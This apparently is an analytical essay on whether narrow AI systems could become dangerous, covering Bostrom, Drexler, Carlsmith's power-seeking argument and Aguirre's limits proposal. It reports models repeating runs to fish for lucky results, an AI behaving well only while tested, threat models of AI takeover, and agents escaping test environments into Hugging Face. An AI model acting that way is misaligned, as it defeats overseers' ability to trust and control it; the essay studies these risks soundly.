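In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would make an AI very powerful if it far surpassed people in them: improving AI, strategy, persuasion, hacking, developing technology and making money. He argues that an AI with the first ability could use it to acquire the other five. An AI that began with a different one might acquire the rest indirectly. A brilliant strategist, for example, could arrange for human programmers to improve it. If Bostrom is right, an AI that at first far surpasses people in only one of these fields could come to do so in all six, unless someone stops it.

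AI research involves many different jobs, though his argument treats improving AI as one ability. Epoch AI has divided the research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. A program can be excellent at one of these tasks while people still have to do the rest. In 2017 Google announced AutoML, which designed image-recognition networks about as good as those Google's researchers designed, but it didn't go on to acquire other abilities.

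Today's AI agents can do many more of these jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
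| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Both rows of the table show fast progress, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The success rates are still low for an AI working alone. If a project had five independent tasks and the agents had a 46% chance of completing each, they would finish the whole project without help only about 2% of the time ($0.46^5 \approx 0.02$). With a 79% chance at each task, they would finish it about 31% of the time. Researchers who step in when an agent fails can still save a great deal of time, which is one reason AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone.

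Inventing a better method is harder than finishing an assigned task. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, could invent a new way of training language models. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method, and each could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have relied on existing techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

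Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of this work carefully, which makes it less valuable.

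Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still didn't fully match it, so they had trouble both having a good idea and carrying it out. But the standard was demanding, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and many ideas that human researchers try don't work.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. In each, agents had six days to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then judged the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected their work both times.

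These findings may not hold for long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the acceleration is creating new dangers, and has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

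All of these agents are general language models, so we can't tell from them whether an AI could be superb at AI research and poor at everything else. An AI that knew nothing about medicine could still write the program that trains a medical model, but it would need medical data and someone to judge the results. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for fields where the data already exist and a computer can check the answers.

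### Many narrow services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that superhuman AI has to be a single agent. He expects a large collection of services, each with a limited job such as translating documents. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task. Rohin Shah (2019), in a piece also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that under this model an intelligence explosion could happen before anyone builds a general agent.

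Engineers designing an aircraft, for example, could ask one service for designs, another for the cost of each design and a third for ways each might fail, and then choose a design themselves. None of these services would need a goal beyond its own job. Together they would still have as wide a range of abilities as a general agent, so people could use them to do as much harm. Drexler lists misuse among the risks and also warns that such services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks services may be safer and easier to control than agents but shares the concern about misuse.

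Narrow programs can also cause harm that nobody intended. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs, each doing a single, limited job, reacted to a large sale and to each other, and American share prices briefly lost almost $1 trillion in value. One exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon. If programs like these ran a country's electricity or food supply, a similar failure might be much harder to reverse.

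Drexler also argued that general agents would offer no compelling advantage over services. That argument looks weak now, because many people want to give an AI a goal and leave it to work, and companies sell agents for this. Four years later, Drexler wrote that his model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. His model fits the way companies sell AI better than the way they build it, since one broad AI model can provide many separate services.

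Drexler thinks people can readily prevent AI systems from colluding, for instance when one system checks another's work. That would be harder if both were copies of the same model, because they would tend to share the same faults.

### An AI that takes power

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that people lose control of. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI with a goal that people oppose might actively resist them, because most goals are easier to achieve with more power. His argument requires an AI with three properties:

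- advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military or political strategy;
- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world;
- strategic awareness, meaning that this model is reasonably accurate about what the AI would gain by having power over people.

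*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds situational awareness, which means that an AI knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. This knowledge would help it behave well only while people are testing it.

To meet the requirement for advanced capability, an AI needs to excel at only some of the tasks. Planning and strategic awareness require much more breadth. A chess program plans very well, but its model of the world contains only a chessboard. Even an AI that was superhuman at only one thing would have to know about people, money, computers and governments to plan a takeover.

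Such an AI could do without many other abilities if people or other machines supplied them. For example, political leaders have seized power without knowing how to build a tank.

| Ability | Could an AI take power without it? |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Yes, if existing technology is enough |
| Hacking | Yes, if people give it access or it can persuade them to |
| Persuasion | Perhaps, if it already controls important systems |
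| Physical work | Yes at first, but people could later refuse to work for it |
| Planning over long periods | Probably not |
| Understanding how people would respond | Probably not |

Physical work matters most for whether a takeover would last. An AI that depended on people to run power stations and repair its computers could do a lot of damage, but it would be vulnerable for as long as they could stop working. To keep control, it would need capable robots or a reliable way to make people obey.

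Current models seem to be bad at long plans. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. An AI that can't reliably do an office job would probably struggle to carry out a secret plan against people who were trying to stop it. But an AI too unreliable for a job might still cause a catastrophe, because it might need to succeed only once.

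Carlsmith divides his argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with the three properties | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that people would still want to use | 40% |
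| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Breadth matters most for the first and fifth steps. Someone who thought a narrower AI could still meet the three requirements might raise the first probability, since such an AI should be easier to build. But they might also cut the fifth from 40% to 10%, because people could exploit whatever the AI was bad at. That change alone would reduce the total from 5% to about 1.3%. In Carlsmith's fifth step, however, many systems could disempower people together, so one could make up for another's weaknesses.

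Carlsmith is also cautious about the common argument that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Intelligence may bring that kind of power only when it is broad enough to produce technology and large organisations. He suggests that a full version of the argument may require AI to automate more human abilities than his own definition requires.

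In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes. These agents were general models that could plan, write programs and use computers, so the incidents provide little evidence about what a narrow system could do.

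### Can a system stay narrow?

Developers might try to make an AI safe by teaching it only useful skills and leaving out dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving either involves the same steering, braking and watching the road, so developers would have to add a special feature to stop the AI from driving red cars. If that feature failed, the AI could drive both.

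Games show that some skills are separate from general intelligence. Some experts had predicted that a computer would need general intelligence to play Go at a superhuman level, but AlphaGo did so without it. Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo to show why a narrow system can be safer. A general AI that had to win a match might work out that its opponent needed sleep and that it could wake him by placing a phone call through the internet. AlphaGo could never form such a plan, because it considered only legal moves.

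Most of the skills that worry people fall between the two examples. Yudkowsky considers it plausible that an AI could be a superhuman engineer while knowing little about human psychology, at least at a given moment. The risk depends on how easily it could learn the rest. The training experiments on language models suggest that this ease varies, since practice at an arithmetic game made one model better at science, but training on mathematics made another worse at most other subjects.

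Developers can also try to remove a field from a general model. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the text they used to train language models. The models were no worse at unrelated subjects. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it. This suggests that fields can be separated more than the comparison with cars implies. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it with a question, so an AI that can search the internet might recover much of what the developers removed. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing knowledge itself.

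A system is therefore more likely to stay narrow if its developers build it for a single job, as AlphaGo's developers did, than if they restrict a general model. But for many jobs the general model is cheaper, because it already exists.

### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AI from combining three properties that *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) calls autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting independently, and intelligence here means matching or exceeding people at the tasks in question. He defines AGI as AI that has all three to a high degree. He told TWiT, a podcast network, that most AI systems were still tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something".

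He wants countries to agree on hard limits that keep AI's general ability at about the human level. They would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which people can control because it lacks at least one of the three properties. For instance, a self-driving car can be autonomous without being general. *Keep the Future Human* argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI, and that they are "probably, in principle" manageable. If researchers later found strong guarantees of safety, the world could decide to go beyond these limits.

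The proposal directly addresses the kind of AI Carlsmith describes, which needs to plan independently and understand much of the world. It does less to prevent misuse, because a tool that follows its user's instructions will also do so when the user is a criminal. Aguirre accepts that Tool AI would carry risks and worries that it could concentrate power in a few hands.

Keeping the three properties apart would also be hard. Each is a matter of degree, so regulators would have to decide how much of each to allow. Autonomy is especially easy to add. A programmer can take a general model that only answers questions and write a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out its answers. Companies already do something similar when they turn language models into agents. A rule that allowed general, highly intelligent models as long as they weren't autonomous would depend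 on nobody taking this step.

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly by capping the computing power that developers can use, which is easier to measure than generality. But a fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, after five years the cap would allow systems that would originally have needed 32 times the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and developers would have a reason to resist each time.

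An AI that works independently and is superhuman at AI research, but weak in other fields, also has only two of the three properties. If Bostrom is right, it could build a system that has all three, so the limits would need a separate rule for AI research.
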